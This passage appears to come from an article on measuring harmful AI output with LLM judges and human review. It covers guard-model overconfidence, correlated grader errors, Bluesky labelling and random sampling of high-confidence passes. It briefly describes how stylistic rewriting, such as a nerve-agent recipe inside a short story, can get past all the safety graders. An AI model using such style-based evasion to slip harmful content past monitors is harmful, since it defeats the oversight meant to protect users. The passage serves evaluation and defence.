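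Statistical correction fixes the total but doesn't change individual verdicts. A moderator deciding on a particular story needs a better verdict on that story, which human review can provide. Reviewers can't read everything, so most systems send them only the texts that the graders score with low confidence.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) tests how well the safety of 31 models holds up under changes of style. It labels each reply by the majority verdict of three LLM judges, and people review replies that have no majority or are flagged as uncertain. Three "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts always produce a majority, so unless a judge fails to answer, people review only the replies flagged as uncertain.

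Routing uncertain cases to reviewers works only if graders give low confidence scores to the texts they get wrong, and they may not do so on unusual text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research showing that guard models tend to be overconfident, more so on replies from attacked or unfamiliar models. Disagreement between graders isn't a reliable signal either, because models often make the same mistakes, as two did on the GitHub conversations. If three graders all pass a nerve-agent recipe because it appears in a short story, it won't be sent to a reviewer.

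Harmful posts can go unlabelled even when people help moderate, as they do on Bluesky. An automated service assigns six of Bluesky's nine main labels, and human moderators assign the other three. Majumdar and colleagues collected the 1,000 unlabelled posts that most resembled posts Bluesky had already labelled, and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. The rate for ordinary unlabelled posts is much lower, because this sample was chosen to find missed harm.

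Evaluators can account for confident errors by having people review a random sample of the texts graded with high confidence, as well as those graded with low confidence. Suppose the graders have low confidence on 1,000 of 10,000 stories and pass the other 9,000 with high confidence. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find 300 harmful. They then read a random 300 of the 9,000 and find 15 harmful, or 5%, which implies about 450 harmful stories in that group. The estimated total is 750, or 7.5% of all the stories, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Without the random sample, the evaluator would have reported 3%.
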